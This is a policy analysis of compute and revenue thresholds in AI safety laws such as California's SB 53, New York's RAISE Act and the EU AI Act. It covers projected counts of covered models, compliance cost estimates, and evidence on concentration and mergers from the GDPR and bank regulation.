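For its May 2025 projection, Epoch AI first estimated the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would be spread below the largest one much as they were between 2010 and 2024, and drew random samples to estimate how many models would exceed each threshold. The projection covers "notable" models, mostly those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive or the best of their time.

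| Scenario | Largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP would delay the increase by about a year at first, but more than 100 models would still exceed it by 2030 in the median scenario.

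The later figures are probably too low, because models far behind the leaders are less likely to count as notable. Of the at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in mid-2025, only 84 were notable and had a compute estimate. By 2030, 10^26 FLOP may be as far behind the largest models as 10^23 FLOP was in mid-2025. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, if current trends continue, the largest models that year will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025.

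Another 2025 forecast used the same database of notable models. The researchers modelled how releases were distributed across levels of training compute from 2017 to 2023, then simulated releases up to 2028. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence. They also expected the number of models added to grow each year. When they instead counted models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their median forecast was steady at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

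The two forecasts roughly agree. Epoch AI's median forecast is 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028, and reaching 235 by 2030 would then take about 78 new models a year. Only 11 models released in 2030 would be trained with more than a tenth of the compute used in the largest run.

The number of models above 10^26 FLOP may so far be growing more slowly than the median projections. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has only two, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Eight others, all from OpenAI and Google, have no numerical estimate. The median projection was 10 by the start of 2026. If the largest training runs had grown 4.6-fold a year since Grok-3's release in February 2025, they would have reached about 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, but the figure quoted for leading models in that month's dispute over Anthropic's draft bill was about 10^27. Most of Anthropic's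 2026 models also stayed below 10^26, so the count at the start of 2027 could well fall short of 30.

The number of models still matters to a regulator. The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers were due to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the second forecast is right and the unit does not grow, each person will be responsible for roughly three to nine models by the end of 2028.

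### More models, but how many more companies?

Growth in the number of covered models doesn't necessarily increase the number of covered companies. Eight developers that each released five covered models a year would produce 160 in four years without any new company crossing the threshold. The law firm Baker Botts cites Epoch AI's projection in *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (Baker Botts, 2025) and expects the growth in models to bring "far more companies" under the law, but Epoch AI left the number of developers to future work.

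Its mid-2025 list shows how differently the two counts can behave. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, while four of the 12 developers had only one model each. Applying higher thresholds to the same list gives:

| Threshold | Models with an estimate above it | Models with no estimate | Developers above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 16 | 8 | 8 |
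| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 8 | 2 to 4 |

Doubling the European threshold would have left Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and Nvidia with no models above it. Of these four developers, only Inflection was a startup. Mistral would have stayed above the threshold because its second large model was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The number of companies covered matters more for competition than the number of models, because a developer incurs much of the compliance cost with its first covered model. As compute gets cheaper, more of the companies crossing the threshold for the first time will be small, though in California they would have only the lighter duties at first.

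### Revenue thresholds move more slowly

Inflation gradually lowers a fixed revenue threshold in real terms. At 3% inflation a year, $500 million in ten years will be worth about $372 million in today's dollars. California's definition doesn't adjust for inflation, but the effect is tiny compared with the changes in compute.

Market growth has a larger effect. AI companies' combined annual revenue reached tens of billions of dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI (2026). If the total was $40 billion, a company with $500 million in revenue had 1.25% of the market. If the market grew tenfold, the same revenue would be 0.125% of it. The threshold would then cover companies further behind the leaders, as a fixed compute threshold does. But if the threshold is meant to identify companies that can afford compliance, market growth does not make it outdated, because a company with $500 million in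 revenue can still pay a $10 million compliance bill however large its competitors have become.

Revenue growth since legislators drafted SB 53 in 2025 can have moved only some large developers past the law's $500 million threshold. Six of the 12 on Epoch AI's list (Google, Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco) belong to groups whose sales passed that level long ago, so only the compute test determines whether the law covers them. OpenAI and Anthropic are now far above the revenue threshold too. Some of the others are private companies that do not publish their sales, so an exact count is difficult. Software companies that build products on other developers' models may also have passed $500 million, but the law does not cover them unless they train a large model themselves.

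Brookings estimated that SB 53 covered five to eight companies. It also wrote that no existing model met the compute threshold, which conflicts with Epoch AI's list. New York's register of large frontier developers should give officials a firmer number in 2027.

### Who can change the numbers

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the yearly review of SB 53's definitions as the answer to "scope creep". California's Department of Technology conducts the review and recommends changes in an annual report, but legislators can ignore them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with the annual report to address opponents' concerns, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly.

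The statute also limits what the California Department of Technology is likely to recommend. Under the statute, the definition of a frontier model should cover models "at the frontier", which suggests a higher threshold as the leading developers advance. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute meets these three criteria better than capability tests do. The legislature's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), leave the regulation of dangerous models behind the frontier to future laws.

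The European Commission can change its 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission had not used this power by July 2026, despite pressure from France and Germany to raise the threshold.

### California's proposal to lower its threshold

While European governments were asking for a higher threshold, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed a lower one. She introduced the ASSURE Act, or AB 1, on 7 December 2026, less than a month before the Department of Technology's first report was due. The bill would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. It would also base the heavier duties on spending. Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) defines a large frontier developer as one that spends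 more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP makes sense if lawmakers want to keep covering the same level of ability. The 10^26 threshold dates from October 2023. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model from that time with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026. Even at the slowest estimated rate of improvement, the developer would need only 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore restore most, but perhaps not all, of the original coverage.

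It would also cover many more companies. Of the three hypothetical companies, Alder, the well-funded laboratory with few sales, would move from light duties to full ones. Birch, the software company, is exempt under SB 53 because its largest training run used 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Under AB 1, it would have full duties if at least a quarter of its $400 million research budget counted as frontier research. The full duties would also be heavier than they are now, because large developers would have to accept evaluators assigned by the state.

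The bill followed recommendations from the governor's office in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes one of them, which was to set statewide baseline standards for all AI companies. If every developer had some duties, the threshold would determine only the additional duties of the largest ones.

### Updating and investment

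A company like Birch could reasonably complain that it raised money and planned its training runs under one rule and may have to operate under another. Suppose its investors see a 40% chance that the threshold will fall, after which compliance would cost $10 million a year. The expected cost is $4 million a year, which is only 1% of a $400 million research budget but about 3.6% of the budget of a startup that spends $110 million a year. The startup's investors might wait for the legislature to decide.

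Lowering a threshold disrupts plans more than raising it, because companies that expected to be exempt have new costs. When a threshold rises, some companies will have spent money on compliance they no longer need, but they can cut their spending on it in future.

Leaving the figures alone does not give investors certainty either. California's legislators took away the attorney general's power to adjust the definition, and 14 months after the governor signed SB 53, they had a bill before them that would change the figures and what one of them measures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies, so investors should have expected it to change.

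Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by announcing each new threshold a year before it takes effect. Developers usually plan a large training run months ahead, so most could adjust. But if efficiency triples in a year, a threshold chosen to match a particular level of ability would be three times too high by the time it took effect.

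## Do compliance costs raise market concentration?

A company covered by an AI law has to pay for staff, tests and documents, and a larger competitor can spread the same costs over more sales. Economists have studied how such costs affect smaller firms under European privacy law and across the American economy. For AI laws, only rough estimates of the costs themselves exist, and most are far below the hypothetical $10 million.

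### The same bill for three developers

Suppose a law costs every developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. This is the cost as a share of revenue, first with no exemption and then with an exemption for developers with revenue of up to $500 million:

| Developer | Revenue | No exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| Middle-sized | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
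| Very large | $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

A developer that keeps 10% of its sales as profit before compliance costs needs $100 million in sales to cover those costs. Without an exemption, the small developer would lose money and might close or sell itself to a larger company. The middle-sized developer would lose a sixth of its profit, and the very large one would lose 0.2%.

The exemption helps small developers but not middle-sized ones. Among the companies that still pay, those with sales just above $500 million now bear the heaviest burden relative to their size, and they compete with exempt companies just below the threshold. A rival with $450 million in sales saves $10 million, enough to pay for a training run of 10^25 FLOP at October 2026 compute rental prices. Companies of this size are the most likely to challenge the leaders because they already have customers and can afford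 large models.

A fixed compliance cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so a challenger has no immediate reason to raise its prices. The cost harms the challenger more slowly, by leaving it less money for research or by leading investors to put their money elsewhere.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. Take a market with one leader at 50%, five challengers at 8% each and ten small firms at 1% each:

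50² + 5 × 8² + 10 × 1² = 2,830

If the small firms close and their customers all go to the leader, the index rises to 3,920. If an exemption keeps them open but each challenger loses two percentage points to the leader, it rises to 3,790, which is nearly as high even though no company has closed. A cost of 1.7% of revenue is unlikely to drive away a quarter of a challenger's customers, so the example exaggerates the effect. But it shows why the number of surviving startups is a poor measure of whether an exemption has protected competition.

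### Website suppliers under European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits how companies collect and share personal data, has few exemptions for small firms, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media buttons. The researchers used software that visited more than 27,000 leading websites 14 times between 23 May and 3 December 2018. The software appeared to each site as a user in France and recorded which suppliers' servers the page contacted. The researchers defined a supplier's market share as its share of all links between websites and suppliers.

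Within a week of the deadline, the average website had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4. Concentration rose at the same time:

| Market | HHI before | HHI after one week | Change after one week | Change by December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
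| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google and Facebook account for all of the first week's increase in concentration. Among the other suppliers, concentration fell by about 6%. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

The suppliers' own compliance costs were not necessarily the reason. Websites chose which suppliers to keep, and Johnson and colleagues suggest they may have preferred large ones because large suppliers had better products or seemed legally safer. AI customers could do the same. A bank might choose the larger of two developers for its bigger legal department, even if the law exempts the smaller one and costs it nothing.

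Most of the increase had disappeared by December. Advertising, which regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3% more concentrated than before the law. Weak enforcement may explain some of this decline, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The study can't show whether the increase would have lasted if websites had expected heavy fines.

The study also had no unaffected websites for comparison, because foreign sites with European visitors may have to obey the GDPR too. Websites had been adding suppliers at about 6% a year before the law, so some of the later recovery was probably ordinary growth. The one-week results are more reliable, since little else is likely to have changed so suddenly. But they cover only market shares, and it is unclear whether websites ended up paying higher prices.

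### The missing apps

Compliance costs can also weaken competition by discouraging new products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

Janßen and colleagues assume that developers launch an app only if they expect its revenue to exceed the cost of making it. The GDPR raised that cost and reduced revenue from targeted advertising, so fewer apps were worth launching. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total, which suggests that developers had trouble predicting which apps would be unpopular. They estimate that consumers' benefit from apps would eventually be 32% lower than without the law. The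 success of AI startups is hard to predict too, so a cost that discourages many weak ones could also discourage a future leader.

In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already built.

A University of Oxford (2022) response raises a serious objection to the finding that the GDPR removed a third of apps. It argues that Google itself removed many of them. In 2018, ten years after its store opened, Google began removing apps that developers had not updated, and it had recently become better at detecting copies of popular apps. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the GDPR took effect, compared with 8% before.

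Google's clean-up casts less doubt on the finding about new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps on Apple's store also fell by half by late 2018, which the clean-up can't explain. But the decline began on both stores before the law took effect, perhaps because developers saw the law coming or because the app market was slowing anyway.

A drop in the number of apps also doesn't necessarily increase market concentration. A store could lose a million apps that hardly anyone used without the leading apps gaining many users.

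The GDPR applies to far more companies than AI safety laws do. Even two people selling an app in Europe had to follow it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's law doesn't treat companies as frontier developers if they only use, license, host or build on other developers' models, so two people selling a chatbot built on someone else's model have no duties under it. The fall in new apps is therefore a poor guide to how many AI startups a law like New York's would discourage.

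### Compliance work by size of firm

The GDPR studies do not compare what small and large companies spent on compliance. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated compliance spending for American firms of every size. They judged how closely each of 19,636 job tasks relates to government rules, then used a federal survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to calculate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on such tasks. The average share was 1.34% under their narrowest definition and 3.33% under a broad one that includes tax work.

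The share of wages that firms spend on compliance rises with size up to about 500 employees and then falls. At the peak, it is about 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. If the smallest firms spent 1%, firms with 500 employees would spend about 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise partly to exemptions, which shield small firms from many rules. Above 500 employees, fixed costs seem to matter more, because large firms can hire specialists and centralise the work. They found no sign that the pattern arises because inspectors treat small and large firms differently. The pattern also appears among firms that operate in only one state, so larger firms' need to follow several states' laws can't be the only cause.

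An exemption would produce roughly this pattern among AI developers, with the heaviest burden on mid-sized firms, but the differences are small. A firm with 500 employees who earn $100,000 each has a wage bill of $50 million. At the rates above, complying as cheaply as the largest firms would save it only about $110,000 a year, which is unlikely to decide who leads a market.

These figures may understate the burden on the smallest firms. Trebbi and colleagues leave out payments to outside lawyers and accountants, whom small firms may rely on more, and do not separately measure the one-off cost of learning the rules. Their data also cover only existing firms, so they miss people whom regulation discouraged from starting one. The peak at 500 employees is an average over many industries and is less pronounced in some of them, such as manufacturing, so it is not a forecast for AI.

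### Estimates for AI laws

The US Commerce Department made one of the few official estimates of the compliance burden of AI rules on developers. A rule it proposed after President Biden's 2023 order would have required companies with the largest models or computing clusters to report to the government every quarter. The department expected this to take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. Three industry groups called this estimate much too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Peko Wan, the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

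Such estimates can be badly wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a review by federal auditors that found one estimate as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, estimated the cost of complying with the RAISE Act by asking leading chatbots to read the bill. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for a frontier developer's first year, and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each year after that. Rinehart, who criticises the bill, takes the wide range as a sign that its costs are unpredictable, but it could equally mean that chatbots are bad at this task. The estimates also date from June 2025, when, by Rinehart's account, the bill still required regular outside audits. Governor Hochul signed the final, lighter version in March 2026, according to a legal alert, *New York Finalizes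 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

California's SB 53 imposes duties similar to those in the final RAISE Act, so Rinehart's figures are also a rough guide to SB 53's paperwork. Developers below the revenue threshold should pay very little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that they can meet the transparency requirement through a model's system card, which developers often publish at release anyway. Large developers have more recurring work because they must review their safety framework every year, explain any material change to it within 30 days, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months.

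The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the European Parliament's strict version of the AI Act would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of total investment per model, for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. At 1.34%, a developer that invested €30 million would pay about €400,000. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, was arguing for stricter rules, and it made the estimate before negotiators had finished the Act and before the EU had a code of practice on how to comply.

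The code gives no cost figure. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, its drafters say only that work on systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged the most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies, but that does not show how well a company with $600 million in revenue could meet them.

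The next table compares the American estimates with revenue and with the cost of a training run at 10^26 FLOP. It prices each hour at $148, which Rinehart cites as a market rate for cybersecurity consultants.

| Estimate | Yearly cost | Share of $20 million revenue | Share of $600 million revenue | Share of a $98 million training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal rule, official estimate (333 hours) | $49,000 | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
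| RAISE bill, highest chatbot estimate (2,810 hours) | $416,000 | 2.1% | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| Proposed federal rule, Wan's highest figure | $815,500 | 4.1% | 0.14% | 0.8% |
| Hypothetical bill | $10 million | 50% | 1.7% | 10% |

Lawyers and AI researchers can cost much more than $148 an hour. But even at $1,000 an hour, the highest estimate of compliance costs for the RAISE bill is $2.8 million, under 0.5% of the middle-sized developer's revenue.

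The estimates based on hours of work probably leave out some of the largest costs. Illinois's yearly audits and the EU's requirements for model evaluation and security could cost far more than paperwork, at least for companies that don't already do these things. Delay could be expensive too. If a model would bring in $120 million a year, releasing it a month late would cost $10 million in sales.

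Differences between laws, such as their deadlines for reporting incidents, add to the work of complying. Trebbi and colleagues found that firms operating in several states spent a larger share of their wage bill on compliance than single-state firms of the same size. Compliance could therefore cost $10 million under the strictest combination of laws, but nothing in the published estimates suggests it would cost that much under California's or New York's law alone.

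### Compute, data and capital

Training a model is also a fixed cost, because the developer pays for the run once, however many customers it has. At October 2026 rental prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $98 million, which is 16% of revenue for the middle-sized developer and 0.2% for the very large one. Like compliance costs, this favours large companies, but it is more than 200 times the highest estimate of the cost of complying with RAISE.

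Catching up with the leaders costs much more. At the same rental prices, a training run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size used for leading models, would cost $980 million. A challenger moving up from 10^26 FLOP would have to spend roughly $880 million more. A compliance bill of $10 million would add about 1% to that.

Ordinary changes in chip prices can also outweigh the cost of complying. The rise in H100 rental prices between March 2024 and October 2026 added about $29 million to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

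The value of data is harder to estimate. A developer with many users can learn from what they ask, and a developer that already has a strong model can use it to generate training data for its next one. Privacy rules may increase this advantage. In the week after the GDPR took effect, concentration rose by 19% among website suppliers that probably used personal data and by 6% among the rest.

Developers also need capital to pay for compute and data long before they have much revenue. Based on the shares of research spending that Epoch AI found, a company whose only final run cost $98 million would spend at least $430 million on research compute. A company that can raise that much can probably raise another $10 million for compliance. Investors might still hesitate if they expect much heavier duties later.

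The California committee likewise attributes the dominance of a few large technology companies to the high cost of developing AI systems. Compliance costs would matter more if the threshold were lower or training became much cheaper. The highest estimate of RAISE compliance costs would add more than 40% to the cost of a $1 million training run.

### Can rules help smaller developers win trust?

Customers often can't tell how carefully a small developer tests its models, so they may choose a well-known company to be safe. If both companies have to pass the same audit, the small one can use the result to reassure customers. An exempt company could pay for an audit voluntarily, but customers may trust its promises less if no regulator can punish it for breaking them.

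*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why companies might benefit from rules that bind them. In its model, one company makes a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. They share the revenue, but each pays for its own safety work.

A simple version shows how this works. Suppose that each unit of safety in the finished product earns $2 million, which the companies split equally, and that a company contributing x units pays x²/2 million dollars. With no rules, each contributes one unit, because a second would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product has two units of safety, and each company earns:

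$2 million − $0.5 million = $1.5 million

Now suppose the law requires the model maker to contribute two units and the finished product to have four. Each company contributes two units and earns:

$4 million − $2 million = $2 million

Neither company would have done the extra work alone, but the rule makes both better off because each can count on the other to do its share.

A weak rule that applies only to the second company can have the opposite effect. If the finished product must have 1.9 units of safety and the model maker has no duties, the model maker can contribute nothing and leave all the safety work to the second company. The model maker then earns $1.9 million and the second company about $95,000. The product is also slightly less safe than it would be with no rules. Since many companies that adapt models are small, this is a reason to doubt that regulating only the use of AI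 would protect small businesses.

Laufer and colleagues assume that safer products earn more money, so their model can't show that customers value safety. The model also describes two companies that work together, whereas the argument about trust concerns a small developer competing with a large one.

The GDPR's common set of rules did not initially help smaller suppliers compete with Google and Facebook, and websites were more likely to drop the smaller suppliers. The law also created demand for privacy-compliance services. By December 2018, websites' use of these services had more than doubled, although from a very low level, and that small market had become 56% more concentrated.

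There is even less evidence about trust in AI developers. Some open-weight developers worry about the White House's review of their closed rivals, which suggests that they see commercial value in official approval, but this does not show how customers behave. Illinois's audits may provide a better test from 2028, if researchers can compare how many business customers middle-sized developers win before and after their first audit.

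## Do thresholds change mergers?

A company that finds compliance expensive can merge with another to share the cost, and one that wants to stay exempt can turn down a merger. Suppose banks with more than $10 billion in assets have to pay $4 million a year for extra supervision. Two banks with $6 billion each might drop a merger that would save them $3 million a year, because together they would be above the threshold.

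A bank with $9.9 billion in assets that expects to cross the threshold soon anyway has a reason to buy another bank. If it grows to $10.1 billion on its own, the $4 million cost comes to about 4 cents per $100 of assets. If it buys a bank with $6 billion in assets, the cost falls to about 2.5 cents per $100.

Merger law also has thresholds. Governments usually review only deals above a certain size, so companies may keep a deal small or split it up to avoid review.

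### Banks near $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 subjected American banks to several new rules once they reached $10 billion in assets. They came under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and had to run yearly stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a bad economy. A cap also roughly halved the fee they earned on each debit card purchase. Congress ended the stress-test requirement for banks of this size in 2018.

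*Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, looked at banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets. In the five years before the Dodd–Frank Act, 48% of the quarterly observations were below $10 billion, compared with 77% in the five years after. Banks just below the threshold crossed it and stayed above it for a year in 15% of cases before the act (25 of 167) and 7% after it (16 of 217). In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (2018), Bouwman, Hu and Johnson also found that banks just below the act's thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly.

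These results show that banks limited their growth, but not whether they did so by turning down mergers. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021) found in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* that banks nearing $10 billion slowed their growth mainly by taking in new deposits at a lower rate. They then grew faster as they crossed the threshold, mainly by buying other banks. While they waited to cross, they earned less on their assets.

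Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion at some point before 2015, only three were still below the $10 billion threshold at the end of 2016. A bank may therefore avoid the threshold for a few years and then cross it by merging.

*Bright Lines*, an earlier brief by the same researchers (Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew, 2018), compared banks approaching $10 billion in assets after Dodd-Frank with similar banks before it. The banks in the later group were more likely to buy another bank, paid more and chose bigger targets. Nicoletti told Knowledge at Wharton that a purchase lets a bank spread its fixed compliance costs over more assets. The 2021 paper also found that the targets were riskier, even though the law was meant to make banking safer.

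When Ballew and colleagues add controls for each bank's permanent characteristics, their estimates stay about the same size but are no longer statistically significant. Many of the banks appear in the data only before or only after the act, so there is little data for comparing the same bank across both periods.

A longer record from the Kansas City Fed also points to mergers. Marsh and Jacobs (2026), in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, followed banks that had less than $10 billion in mid-2010 and survived to the end of 2024:

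| Banks, by size at the end of 2024 | Median yearly growth | Median yearly growth, adjusted for mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Still below $10 billion | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| $10 billion to $50 billion (57 banks) | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| Above $50 billion (4 banks) | 17% | about 7% |

A bank that started with $4 billion would have ended with $7.7 billion if it grew 4.6% a year, and with almost $16 billion if it grew 9.9% a year. Excluding mergers, typical banks that crossed $10 billion grew hardly faster than the others.

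Buying other banks is also a quick way to grow, so mergers would be common among banks that grew past any large size, even one with no legal threshold. The table doesn't distinguish banks that merged because of the threshold from banks that crossed it because they merged. The comparison with the years before Dodd-Frank is better evidence that banks responded to the law.

A merger spreads only fixed costs, such as the cost of preparing for examinations, over more assets. The cap on debit-card fees applies to the whole of the enlarged bank, so a bank above $10 billion that buys a smaller one also loses part of the smaller bank's card fees.

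Banks can save on compliance by merging even when they stay exempt. *U.S. bank M&As in the post-Dodd–Frank Act era* (Leledakis and Pyrgiotakis, 2022) studied 640 mergers announced between 1990 and 2014. Deals that left the combined bank below $10 billion in assets created more value for shareholders after the act than before, and the gain appears to be linked to savings on compliance. Some of the mergers that people blame on thresholds might therefore have happened under a law with no threshold.

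### The $50 billion threshold

Dodd-Frank's next threshold was at $50 billion, where banks faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and had to write plans for their own orderly failure. Ingles and Mickisch (2018), two lawyers at Skadden, wrote in *Upcoming Uptick in Bank M&A Activity* that very few pairs of smaller banks had agreed to a merger that would put the combined bank above $50 billion. New York Community Bancorp gave up its purchase of Astoria, which would have put it above the threshold. Astoria then sold itself to Sterling Bancorp, which stayed well below the threshold at roughly $30 billion. CIT bought OneWest and reached about $65 billion, but investors reacted badly.

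The examples are consistent with banks avoiding mergers because of the threshold, but they don't prove it. Ballew and colleagues found only 25 acquisitions by banks around $50 billion, too few for the method they used at $10 billion. The known costs also look small. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) cites an estimate that the extra rules at $50 billion cost a bank just above it about $1 million a year, which seems unlikely to stop a merger between banks with tens of billions in assets. Either the estimate omits large costs, or the threshold mattered less in these cases than the lawyers suggest.

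In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in two stages, as NYU's *“Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted* describes. Banks with less than $100 billion in assets got relief immediately, and regulators later set new thresholds at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion.

Bankers expected a wave of mergers. Bank Director's *Clearing the Way for M&A*, a piece sponsored by the investment bank D.A. Davidson, reported that mergers were already picking up. Fifth Third announced its purchase of MB Financial the same week President Trump signed the law. The two banks must have been negotiating before then, although they may have expected the bill to pass.

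The largest deal of the period took two banks over the new threshold, the opposite of what a simple account of thresholds would predict. BB&T, with $225.7 billion in assets, and SunTrust, with $216 billion, were both just below it when they agreed in February 2019 to merge into a bank with $442 billion. Representative Maxine Waters called the merger a direct result of deregulation. In *Reg Rollbacks Seen As Bit Player In $28B BB&T-SunTrust Deal* (Hill, 2019), lawyers who advise on bank mergers disagreed. One of them, Rusty Conner, said "You don't do deals for regulatory reasons," and the lawyers said the merger had little to do with the new law, since the combined bank would miss most of the relief.

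Conner may be right about this merger, but it also looks like the way banks crossed the $10 billion threshold, by making a large purchase instead of growing slightly past it. A single deal can't settle the matter. The banks themselves said they wanted the scale to invest in technology.

Data up to 2023 give clearer evidence that the old threshold had discouraged banks from growing past it. The Cleveland Fed found that after regulators removed the $50 billion threshold, banks crossed that size about twice as often and bunched below it less. Pandemic deposits and inflation also made banks bigger in those years, but the number crossing $100 billion rose only from four before the change to five after. Banks instead began to bunch below $100 billion, where a new set of rules now starts.

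The study counts all growth, so it does not show how many banks crossed $50 billion by merging. Few bank purchases are large enough to matter at that size. According to the Congressional Research Service's *BB&T and SunTrust*, 88% of the banks acquired between 2010 and 2019 had less than $1 billion in assets, and only 1% had more than $10 billion.

### When deals escape review

Before 1976, American companies sometimes completed mergers quietly and then dragged out the lawsuits, knowing that courts would struggle to separate the businesses. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 made companies notify the government before large deals. Amendments that took effect in 2001 raised the minimum for notification from $15 million to $50 million, with later adjustments, and removed a separate trigger based on the percentage of shares bought, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*.

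In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared deals that the change had just exempted with larger ones that companies still had to report, and separated mergers between competitors from other mergers. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Newly exempt mergers between competitors rose sharply while other newly exempt mergers did not, although both should have become more common if the exemption had only saved paperwork. Wollmann attributes nearly all of the rise to companies attempting deals that they would not have risked under review.

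The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) puts the scale of this consolidation at more than $50 billion of American output over the ten years after the change. Each deal was small, but such a deal can remove the main competitor from a local market, such as the one for funeral homes.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the change increased mergers but not that the additional mergers did harm. Wollmann treated two companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, and such industries are often far wider than real markets. In 52 of 80 old cartel cases, the industry was at least 100 times the apparent size of the market the cartel affected. Stapp also notes that the authorities blocked very few mergers, about 13 a year before the change and nine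 after. This is only weak evidence against Wollmann's explanation, because companies seldom propose a merger they expect the government to block.

A later study of kidney dialysis clinics, Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers part of Stapp's objection by measuring quality. It reports that mergers exempt from reporting almost never faced enforcement, concentrated local markets and made care worse. Reporting every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have cost about $10 million and brought benefits of roughly $2 billion. Patients can't easily travel far for dialysis several times a week, so a local monopoly probably does more harm than in most industries.

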